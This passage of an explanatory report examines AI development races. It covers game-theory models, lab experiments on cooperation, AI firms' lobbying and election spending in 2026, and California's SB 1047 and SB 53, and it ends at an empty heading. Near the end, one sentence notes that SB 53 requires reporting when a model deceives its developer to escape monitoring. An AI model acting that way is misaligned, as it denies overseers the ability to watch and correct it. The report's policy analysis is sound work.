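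Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and both are stable in between. In that middle range, as in the stag hunt, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster progress on safety and patience about future profits make pacing easier to sustain, but even very fast progress on safety does not rule out a race.

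In this model, pacing means that a firm that is ahead eventually pauses, while the other keeps going at full speed until it catches up. A leader that insisted on both firms slowing equally from the start would be asking for more than the model requires.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Developers often use a new AI model internally before releasing it, and in one version of the mathematical model, rivals see a firm's progress only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival notices and responds, which makes cheating more attractive.

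In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues found that information can be dangerous because teams learn who is ahead just before making a single choice, and a close race tempts them to be reckless. Information can help in Fudenberg and Koh's model because firms keep watching each other and can punish a rival that speeds up. An outside inspector might be able to offer the benefit without the danger by confirming that each firm is keeping to an agreed pace but not publishing exactly how capable its models are.

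### How many firms, and with what resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) focuses on resources instead of information. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI, once built, causes a catastrophe.

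If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry devotes a larger share of those resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical market size, firms race even though building AGI has negative value for them on average. Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI safer in one market and more dangerous in another, even if it slowed development in both.

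Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious publicly owned competitor could each help in some circumstances. Armstrong and colleagues also favoured merging teams. But mergers would leave fewer firms with more power, a drawback that neither model includes.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into three parts: firms prefer earlier profits to later ones, they do not bear all of the danger they create, and they want to beat each other to a prize. An agreement between rivals could weaken the desire to win, but it would not make them more patient, and even a monopolist might develop AI faster than is good for the public.

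### When a rule restrains too much

The penalty in the two-firm game helps both firms, but it could still be bad for the public. Suppose that when both firms hurry, the public gains 10 by getting a useful product sooner and loses 3 in expected harm. The penalty makes the firms better off by 4 in total and the public worse off by 7, so society loses 3. If the expected harm were 30, the same penalty would leave the public better off by 20 and society better off by 24. The firms' payoffs are the same in both cases, so a regulator cannot tell from the firms' behaviour alone whether the penalty is worthwhile and has to estimate the harm.

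*To Regulate or Not*, a 2020 paper by Han and three co-authors, models an idealised AI race. Fernández Domingos and Han tested related strategies on human participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). They list the 2020 model among those in which the advantage of being first can make unsafe development attractive to each developer, even when it makes harm more likely. In 2022, Han and the same three co-authors argued that voluntary safety commitments are a way to avoid over-regulation. In the two-firm game, a voluntary promise could work in the stag hunt, where each firm only needs reassurance that the other will cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each firm would profit by breaking its promise unless the other could see the breach and respond.

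### Five conditions for cooperation and four strategies

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, list five conditions that make firms more likely to cooperate on safety. By cooperating they mean taking proper precautions, and the firms can still compete in everything else. Each condition corresponds to a change in the probability p or in one of the four payoffs that a firm can get. The last column shows how confident a firm in the stag hunt must be that its rival will be careful before the firm will be careful too. Without any of these changes, the firm must think the probability is more than 1/2.

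| Condition | Example of a change in the stag hunt | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p itself rises | still above 1/2, but easier to reach |
| Shared upside | Both careful: 4 instead of 3 | above 1/3 |
| Low exposure | Careful against a hurried rival: 0.5 instead of 0 | above 1/3 |
| Low advantage | Hurried against a careful rival: 1 instead of 2 | above 1/3 |
| Shared downside | Both hurried: 0.5 instead of 1 | above 1/3 |

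OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper, gives examples from other industries. Electronics makers had to stop using lead solder to sell in the European Union. A careful maker had little to fear from a rival that kept using lead, because the rival would lose that market (low exposure). A maker of USB connectors gains nothing by ignoring the standard, because its plugs would not fit most devices (low advantage).

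Askell and colleagues also propose four strategies. The first is to spread accurate beliefs about the risks and about what firms have in common. This helps if firms are in a stag hunt but think they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they are in fact in a prisoner's dilemma, firms with accurate beliefs will only be surer that hurrying is in their interest.

They also want developers to work together on research problems, such as how to verify what an AI system can do. Suppose a shared method made care easier and so added 1.5 to a careful firm's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. A careful firm would then get 4.5 against a careful rival and 1.5 against a hurried one. A firm that hurried would still get 4 and 1, so both firms would be careful even if they distrusted each other. Unlike revealing who is ahead, sharing safety methods can therefore change the payoffs themselves.

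Another strategy is to open more of AI development to outside scrutiny, for example by explaining release decisions or letting visitors into the laboratory. Information about how a firm behaves raises p in the stag hunt, but in the prisoner's dilemma it helps only if somebody can punish any defection it reveals. Askell and colleagues suggest that rivals open up gradually, so that no firm has much to gain by cheating at any one step.

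The remaining strategy is to reward high safety standards and punish low ones. The penalty of 2 is an example of a punishment. Governments could also reward firms that meet the standard, for example with early access to the newest computing hardware.

All this assumes that being first is valuable, and Askell and colleagues admit that it may not be. Companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's mistakes and sometimes do better. They also admit that real firms may neglect safety unintentionally, and that rivals may disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement. In a repeated game, such a misunderstanding could start a round of retaliation.

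### What the models leave out

Every model described here treats a company or a state as a single decision-maker. Real developers contain engineers, executives, directors and investors who may want different things. If a firm's engineers prefer caution and its investors prefer speed, it is unclear whose payoffs the model should use. Askell and colleagues assume for much of their argument that companies care only about profit, although they don't believe it. They warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling and so worsen the problem they want to solve.

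The models also allow for little variety among firms. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams differ in capability, but all want the same prize and dislike each other equally. Real developers differ in wealth and in how soon they need new funding, so a penalty large enough to restrain one could barely affect another, or could bankrupt it.

These models usually leave out governments or treat each as a single state racing another. The two-firm game assumes a regulator that wants both firms to be careful. A real government may also want military power, tax revenue or a lead over a foreign rival, and different parts of it may pursue these aims separately. If one department fined firms 2 for hurrying and another paid them a subsidy of 2 for it, the two would cancel out and the firms would be back in the prisoner's dilemma.

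## Experiments on competition, communication and shared risk

Real people may not always choose the option with the highest payoff, as the players in the mathematical models do, so researchers pay volunteers to play similar games and watch what they do. Researchers can also change one rule at a time and compare the results, which nobody can do with real AI companies.

### An AI race played for money

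Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a paid-research website, and 340 of them finished the experiment. Each player represented a company in a technological race against one anonymous opponent. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward by 1 step, and Unsafe, which moved it by 1.5. They saw each other's past choices but could not talk. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the average race would last nine rounds.

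The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Choosing Unsafe also paid better in every round, earning 2.4 points against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for choosing Safe. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance of losing everything.

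Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, recording their hypotheses and planned tests before collecting any data so that they couldn't find a pattern in the results and then claim to have expected it. They predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict Unsafe play. Neither prediction came true. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk.

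In this game a tiny lead won the whole prize, so that result does not show that people ignore danger. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe ties and gets 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins and gets 110.4 points, unless there is a setback. Allowing for that risk, the player can expect about 99 points if the maximum risk is 90% and 103 if it is 60%. A selfish player would therefore gain from choosing Unsafe once in both versions, and the higher maximum reduces that gain only slightly.

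After seeing how people played, Fernández Domingos and Han added the version with a 10% maximum, in which players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. A simple comparison suggests that these players were more reckless than those in the other two versions, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for age, sex, nationality and taste for risk. The three versions also ran at different times and drew different people. South Africans made up 69% of the players analysed in the 10% version and 23% of those in the 60% version.

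The best-known findings come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns after the data are in. If they look at enough patterns, some will appear by chance, so an exploratory finding is more a reason to run another experiment than a settled result. Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. The fullest version of the main analysis implies that if a player had just chosen Safe, was roughly level in the race and would choose Unsafe 50% of the time after an opponent's Safe move, they would choose it about 65% of the time after an Unsafe one. The preregistered type of analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, gives about 57%, and the effect falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

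The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first-round choice. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggested that being behind made Unsafe slightly less likely. Players also fell behind partly because of their own earlier choices, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Experimenters could separate them better by deciding who starts behind. Kassab and Xie (2025) did this with a laboratory patent race in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, though their players chose how much to invest in research, not how safely to do it.

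Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that policy should reduce competitive pressure. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because every pair played under the same rules, with no less competitive version for comparison. They acknowledge this limit, and also that the risk in their game was private. A losing player could take any risk without suffering a setback, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model both firms share the danger.

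Running the race with AI systems instead of people would be cheaper. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Humans Are More Diverse*, using seven language models in races of two to five players. A model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate its payoff, and rewording the same game could change its choices. The researchers do not regard the models as substitutes for human players.

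### What talking adds

Letting players talk is one of the most reliable ways to get them to cooperate. Most of the evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, known as social dilemmas. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) analysed 35 years of these experiments and found that pure self-interest usually failed to predict what people did, and that communication was the strongest and most consistent predictor of cooperation.

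*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 measurements of how communication affects cooperation. On average, communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations, so a typical player who could talk was more cooperative than about 84% of those who could not. Talking face to face had a much larger effect (1.21) than written messages (0.46). Communication also helped more in larger groups, which is encouraging for an industry with several frontier developers. Whether people talked before or during the game made no clear difference.

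Simple game theory has trouble explaining these results, because talking doesn't change anyone's payoff. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) tested three explanations: people feel closer after talking, they make promises they don't like to break, or they learn whether the other person is likely to cooperate. Face-to-face conversation raised cooperation by 56 percentage points, and the third explanation accounted for about 74% of the increase, as conversation helped cooperative people recognise each other. The heads of two AI companies might learn to trust each other in this way, but their trust would not automatically extend to each other's boards or successors.

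Written messages can also increase cooperation, at least when the partner is cooperative. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment with 234 people, most participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Cooperation was 49% without communication and 84% when players could chat with the AI before the first round. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. Players who could chat cooperated at least as much with the AI as others did with a human, but they tended to cooperate with the AI unconditionally, whereas those playing a human responded in kind. The AI started by cooperating and rarely cheated first, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of talking to a rival who intends to cheat.

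### Averting a shared loss

A group facing a common disaster can be closer to a stag hunt, because everyone may be willing to pay for protection but nobody wants to pay in vain. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) studied this with a game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Each member of a group of six received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had not contributed. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version.

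If the members of a group reached the €120 target by contributing equally, each gave €20 and kept €20. If nobody contributed, each member would keep, on average, €4 when the risk was 90%, €20 when it was 50% and €36 when it was 10%. Only the 90% version gave a selfish group a clear reason to contribute. Yet only about half of the groups in that version reached the target, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018), which describes the original results and a repeat of the 90% version. A high risk that everyone understood was therefore not enough to ensure agreement.

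*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports that groups in this kind of game also did better when members could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Communication did not change the behavior of free riders, who let others pay, but it made cooperative members more willing to keep paying when the fund was behind schedule. For AI companies, this suggests that meetings could keep willing developers committed to a precaution, while an unwilling developer would probably need a penalty.

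### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski and colleagues told their players exactly how much money would prevent the loss. Real groups may be unsure how bad a disaster would be, or how much restraint would prevent it. These two kinds of uncertainty have very different effects.

Suppose five members of a group have contributed €100 between them, and the sixth has €40 left and must decide whether to contribute €20. If the group raises less than €120, all members lose their remaining money, so the sixth member keeps €20 by contributing and nothing by refusing. Now suppose failure is equally likely to cost members half of their remaining money or all of it. Refusing would leave the sixth member with €10 on average, so contributing is still better.

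If the threshold is uncertain, a selfish sixth member would instead refuse to pay. Suppose the players again lose everything if they fail, but the amount needed is equally likely to be anywhere between €60 and €180. Paying raises the chance of avoiding the loss from a third to a half, but the sixth member would keep an average of €10 by paying and about €13 by refusing.

Real players follow much the same pattern. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups almost always avoided a dangerous threshold when they knew where it was. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when groups didn't know where the threshold was. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), they found that groups could cope with a little uncertainty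 about the threshold but failed once that uncertainty passed a certain point.

*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports a similar experiment, in which every group succeeded when it knew the threshold. Groups did especially badly when they knew neither the threshold nor the odds that it would be high or low. Groups did better when members showed early on that they were willing to contribute and to share the burden fairly.

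*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) reviews these experiments and notes that players who knew the threshold generally proposed, pledged and contributed similar amounts. Players who didn't know it pledged less than they had proposed, then contributed less than they had pledged. Still, players cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

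AI companies face both kinds of uncertainty, since experts disagree about how capable a system must be to become dangerous and how much harm it could do. If the companies behave like the players, better evidence of where the danger starts would do more to bring about an agreement than better estimates of the harm. That evidence would not have to be exact, because groups coped with small uncertainties. A government could also set a definite limit and fine any company that crossed it. Companies would then know exactly when they would be fined, even if the point at which disaster would occur remained unknown. None of these experiments tested such a fine.

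### From players to boards and governments

A player who risks £2 may behave differently from a director who risks billions. But in Sally's analysis, the effect of money was the opposite of the self-interest model's prediction that larger sums make people more selfish. This is some reason not to dismiss experiments just because the payments are small, though no laboratory can offer stakes close to those of an AI company.

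Boards and governments also decide on behalf of other people. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) had representatives play the shared-loss game for groups that could re-elect them or vote them out. People chose representatives who used extortion, which means pressing others to cooperate while securing the larger gain for oneself. Shareholders and voters who want an agreement might likewise prefer a negotiator who makes rivals carry most of the burden.

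Role-playing games include more of the politics. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions, held over four years, of Intelligence Rising, a game about possible AI futures. The facilitators saw races destabilise the simulated world, and found that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe and that corporate and national interests were hard to align. Their observations are useful for spotting problems that a two-choice game leaves out, but they had no comparison group, and what they saw depended partly on the designers' assumptions about how AI would develop.

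The experiments are therefore better evidence about what helps or hinders agreement than about how much. A chat with GPT-5.2 raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, but that is no reason to expect the same increase from a meeting of AI executives. The race and the shared-loss games also left out harm to outsiders, which is the main reason economists give for regulating AI companies. Experimenters could add it by taking money from a third person whenever a player's gamble failed, and then see whether players became more or less careful.

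## What lobbying and election spending records show

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report their spending every quarter, and political committees must report what they spend on elections. These records are good evidence of how much AI companies and their executives spend to influence the rules, but much weaker evidence of what the companies want or whether the spending gets it for them.

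### What a lobbying report contains

Each quarter, a company reports its total lobbying spending, the topics and bills its lobbyists discussed, and the parts of government they contacted. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models, the oversight of AI safety, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Its lobbyists contacted Congress, the White House, the Commerce and State departments, and the Small Business Administration, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Anthropic reported lobbying on the AI provisions of a child safety bill, export controls, and a bill that would make data-centre companies pay electricity costs that now fall on households.

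A company does not have to report which side it took on an issue it lobbied on. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) reports that Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use, also listed export controls among its topics. A company that wanted tighter controls and one that wanted looser ones could file the same entry. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) therefore advises readers to check a company's public statements before deciding whether it supports or opposes a bill.

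Companies also don't have to break down their lobbying totals by topic. Meta spent more than any other technology company in the second quarter of 2026, but its lobbyists worked on children's safety, privacy and energy as well as AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) also lists digital taxes, trade and content moderation among the largest companies' interests. Google spends more on lobbying than OpenAI does, but the totals don't show which company spends more on AI safety rules.

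Companies also lobby through trade associations, which file their own reports. These show what the association spent but not which member asked for what. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million of federal lobbying in the first quarter by 11 technology companies and their associations. It also counted 307 lobbyists working for six of those companies, including 30 at outside firms that represented at least two of the six. Issue One campaigns against the industry's influence, but it took these numbers from public filings.

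### How much the companies spent in 2026

OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures cited in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). OpenAI's spending had nearly doubled in a year and Anthropic's had nearly tripled. The larger companies spent more. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* lists about $6.5 million for Google and $5 million for Microsoft, roughly what they had spent in earlier years. Meta spent about $13 million in the same six months, the sum of $7.1 million in the first quarter (Tech Oversight, 2026) and $5.99 million in the second (Axios).

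In the third quarter, Nvidia spent $2.15 million on lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record for the company. Anthropic had spent $1 million a year earlier. Meta spent $5.9 million, slightly more than the other three together (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, counted about $7.5 million in third-quarter lobbying spending by Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), but the companies' own figures add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to Nvidia using the tax code's definition of lobbying while the other two use the lobbying law's. This makes Nvidia's figure hard to compare with the others, but it cannot explain why the same three figures have two different sums. POGO may have added the reports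 of outside lobbying firms to the companies' own. A company's total is supposed to include what it pays those firms, so adding both would count some of the money twice.

All these sums are small compared with the cost of a serious rule. Spending $2 million to fight the $600 million rule in the earlier worked example would pay off if it made the rule even 0.4 percentage points less likely to pass. So it could make sense for a company to lobby even if it isn't very confident that lobbying works.

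The companies also lobby for reasons other than stopping safety rules. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which had to take its models offline and negotiate. Anthropic's lobbyists also worked that quarter on military purchasing, AI in health care, and funding for a government science programme. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that companies were lobbying as much for government support as against regulation.

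### The industry pays for both sides

Executives and investors have spent far more on elections than their companies have on lobbying. Most of the election money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums to support or attack candidates as long as they don't coordinate with a campaign. Two networks of these committees fought over AI in the 2026 congressional elections.

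The super PAC Leading the Future supports light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave it $25 million in 2026, NDTV Profit reports. His donation is more than ten times what OpenAI spent on lobbying in the first half of the year, and it does not appear in OpenAI's lobbying reports.

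Public First supports stricter safeguards. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that it not spend the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Such a condition may have less effect than it seems to, because a gift for other work can free other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic announced its gift, but many political non-profits, unlike super PACs, don't have to name their donors, so the public can't always trace money that passes through them.

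Both sides of the debate over AI regulation have spent heavily on elections. Public First, which favours regulation, spent more than $63 million by its own count, and Leading the Future, on the other side, spent at least $54 million. These totals are inconsistent with what Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety campaign group, told POGO: "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO also notes that some companies favour more oversight.

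AI developers have paid to promote opposing policies, which we would not expect if they simply bought the policies that suited the industry, as George Stigler's theory might suggest. Anthropic may be spending because of its beliefs about the danger or because it hopes to raise its rivals' costs, and the spending records are consistent with either. A company can also be divided. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act and its embedded evaluators, while its president was among the largest donors to the network that wants light regulation.

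### Why the election totals differ

Reports of the election spending differ widely because they count different things.

| Source and date in 2026 | What the total covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Issue One, April | Money that technology leaders had put into their super PACs | More than $190 million |
| Sledge, 29 October | Spending by the two AI networks in the primaries | $50.7 million |
| Stan, 5 November | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
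| NDTV Profit, after the election | Spending by Public First and Leading the Future, added together | At least $117 million |

The $190 million is what donors gave, much of which the committees had not yet spent. The $79 million excludes campaigns for state office, such as the Florida governor's race, on which Leading the Future spent more than $2 million. Public First's own count may also include costs that a tracker of congressional races would miss, which would help explain why the last total is so much larger.

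Leading the Future also announced more money than it spent. It claimed $140 million in commitments early in the campaign and ended with just over $20 million in the bank. Brockman withdrew a $25 million commitment.

### The fight over Alex Bores

The most expensive contest was the June primary for a Democratic seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing candidate Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge, using federal election records, puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of everything the two networks spent in the primaries.

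Bores came second. Leading the Future could claim to have defeated the author of a law it disliked, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. Public First achieved even less, losing despite outspending its opponents by nearly two to one.

The attack on Bores also created problems for its funders. It mobilised AI safety advocates, according to NDTV Profit, and OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman abandoned his second gift of $25 million. This is a rare case in which employees seem to have changed how an AI executive spent his own money. In October the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

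The networks then largely stayed out of close races. According to Sledge's analysis, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by 29 October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which monitors money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI that might take people's jobs. The networks may also have stayed out to keep friends in both parties, since spending on a race that could decide which party controls Congress would make them enemies whoever won.

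South Carolina was the main exception. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million there on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate, according to Stan, though NDTV Profit reports more than $4.1 million. Graham lost the heavily Republican state to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

### What the November results can prove

Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed won, and two races were undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, including Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had each led work on a major state AI law.

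Leading the Future's higher success rate does not mean that its money was more effective. A donor who backs 48 candidates, each with an 85% chance of winning, can expect about 41 of them to win even if the money doesn't change a single vote. Leading the Future chose many candidates in safe seats, so its record is about what we would expect from choosing likely winners. To measure the effect of the money, researchers would have to compare these candidates with similar ones who received none. Even that comparison would be difficult, because donors choose whom to support partly by guessing who will win.

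Winning candidates may also ignore their backers' wishes. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship and then came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the House candidates who benefited most from the group's support, called for federal guardrails on AI.

The money could still have effects that don't appear in election results. Donors may gain access to legislators, and legislators may avoid writing AI bills for fear of being attacked as Bores was. Access is most useful to people who want to block a law. A bill must pass both houses of Congress and usually needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so opponents have several chances to stop or weaken it. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed to the 60-vote rule after the election.

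But two-thirds of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress will worry more about opposing those voters than about spending by AI groups.

Others spent more than the AI networks that year. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. Musk owns an AI company, but he has many other political interests, so counting all his spending as AI money would be misleading.

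### Influence that spending records miss

Companies can also influence officials by supplying information or by persuading them to see a problem in a particular way. In 2024 Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about this for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials take up. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying, 10 mentioned influence over academic research, and 9 mentioned the management of information. Seven mentioned the companies' prestige, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

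These counts show how many experts thought of each channel, not how well it works. The sample was also only seventeen people, who gave their views before either super PAC network existed. Still, if the experts are right, lobbying reports cover only part of one of the six channels.

One worry is that companies will send regulators so much technical material that nobody else can compete, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner called "information capture". To look for it, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026) collected 13,698 comments that people and organisations sent to federal agencies in 40 consultations on AI. They removed short submissions, duplicates and files they could not analyse, then used language models to find the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

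Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues see little support for the idea that public comments alone let the industry capture regulators through information.

Besides submitting comments, companies meet officials privately. A developer may also influence a regulator by describing its own unpublished tests, which require no citation. Tran and colleagues could have missed some of what companies supplied, because they left out reports attached to submissions and counted trade associations separately from businesses. They also measured only what agencies received, not how agencies used it.

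Earlier research on other industries is mixed on whether comments change final rules. According to Tran and colleagues, Susan Yackee and her co-authors found that businesses and other well-funded commenters have disproportionate influence on final rules. But a later study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies sometimes discuss a comment mainly to defend the rule in court, so a company's comment may be cited in a rule without having changed it.

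Companies also make their case publicly at congressional hearings. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. She found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Their predictions about AI helped them argue for some forms of regulation, and they portrayed alternatives as unworkable or even anti-American.

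Leach identified themes by interpreting the testimony, and another researcher might interpret it differently. She is openly critical of the industry and treats the term "AI" as partly a marketing device. Senators also chose the witnesses, so the witness list reflects whom they wanted to hear as well as whom the companies wanted to send. The hearings show what senators heard, but we would need to follow their later bills and votes to know whether it changed their minds.

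Even sincere talk about safety can weaken regulation. Tran and colleagues cite Yew and Judge's argument that companies' technical claims about AI safety can steer governments away from binding oversight and towards voluntary standards that suit the companies. For example, a developer might tell legislators that its own tests measure danger better than any they could write into law, and ask them to rely on its tests. The developer could be right and still benefit from a standard it can change whenever it likes. Legislators could accept the tests but require the developer to publish the results and get permission before changing the method.

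## State bills that companies fought, changed or backed

California state senator Scott Wiener took two bills on the most capable AI models through the legislature in successive years. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. Companies and investors explained their objections in letters, which show what they wanted far more precisely than lobbying records do. Because the two bills had the same author and governor and involved mostly the same companies, comparing them is a fairly good way to find out what wins a company over.

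The California Senate approved SB 1047 and SB 53 by similar margins. The final vote was 30 to 9 on SB 1047, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, and 29 to 8 on SB 53, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The governor vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, and some of the companies also changed their positions.

### What the two bills required

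The table compares the bills as the legislature passed them, using the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and the text of the signed law in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). Fine-tuning means training a finished model on additional data.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that use more than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million, to train a model, or spend over $10 million fine-tuning one that large; operators of large computing clusters | Developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
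| Duties before training | Secure the model and publish a safety plan | None tied to the start of training |
| Duties before release | Test for catastrophic harm and add safeguards; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a report on the model, with risk assessments from large developers; no ban on release |
| Shutdown | Ability to stop training and every copy the developer controls | None |
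| Liability and penalties | Damages, court orders, and fines of up to 10% of the cost of training computation, or 30% for repeat violations | Fines of up to $1 million per violation; no new liability for harm |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None; large developers describe how they use outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
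| Whistleblowers | All employees, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on serious risks | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |

SB 1047's penalties were much larger than SB 53's. If a developer had spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation, and a court could have added damages. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million. But SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because California can fine a large developer that breaks its own safety plan even if nobody is hurt. SB 1047's large fines would have applied only when a violation caused harm or put the public in imminent danger.

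SB 53 also changed which incidents a developer must report, as well as the deadline. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe. Under SB 53, a developer must report a theft, or a loss of control of a model, only if someone dies or is injured as a result. It must also file a report, even if nobody is hurt, when a model deceives it to escape monitoring in a way that shows the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

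### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

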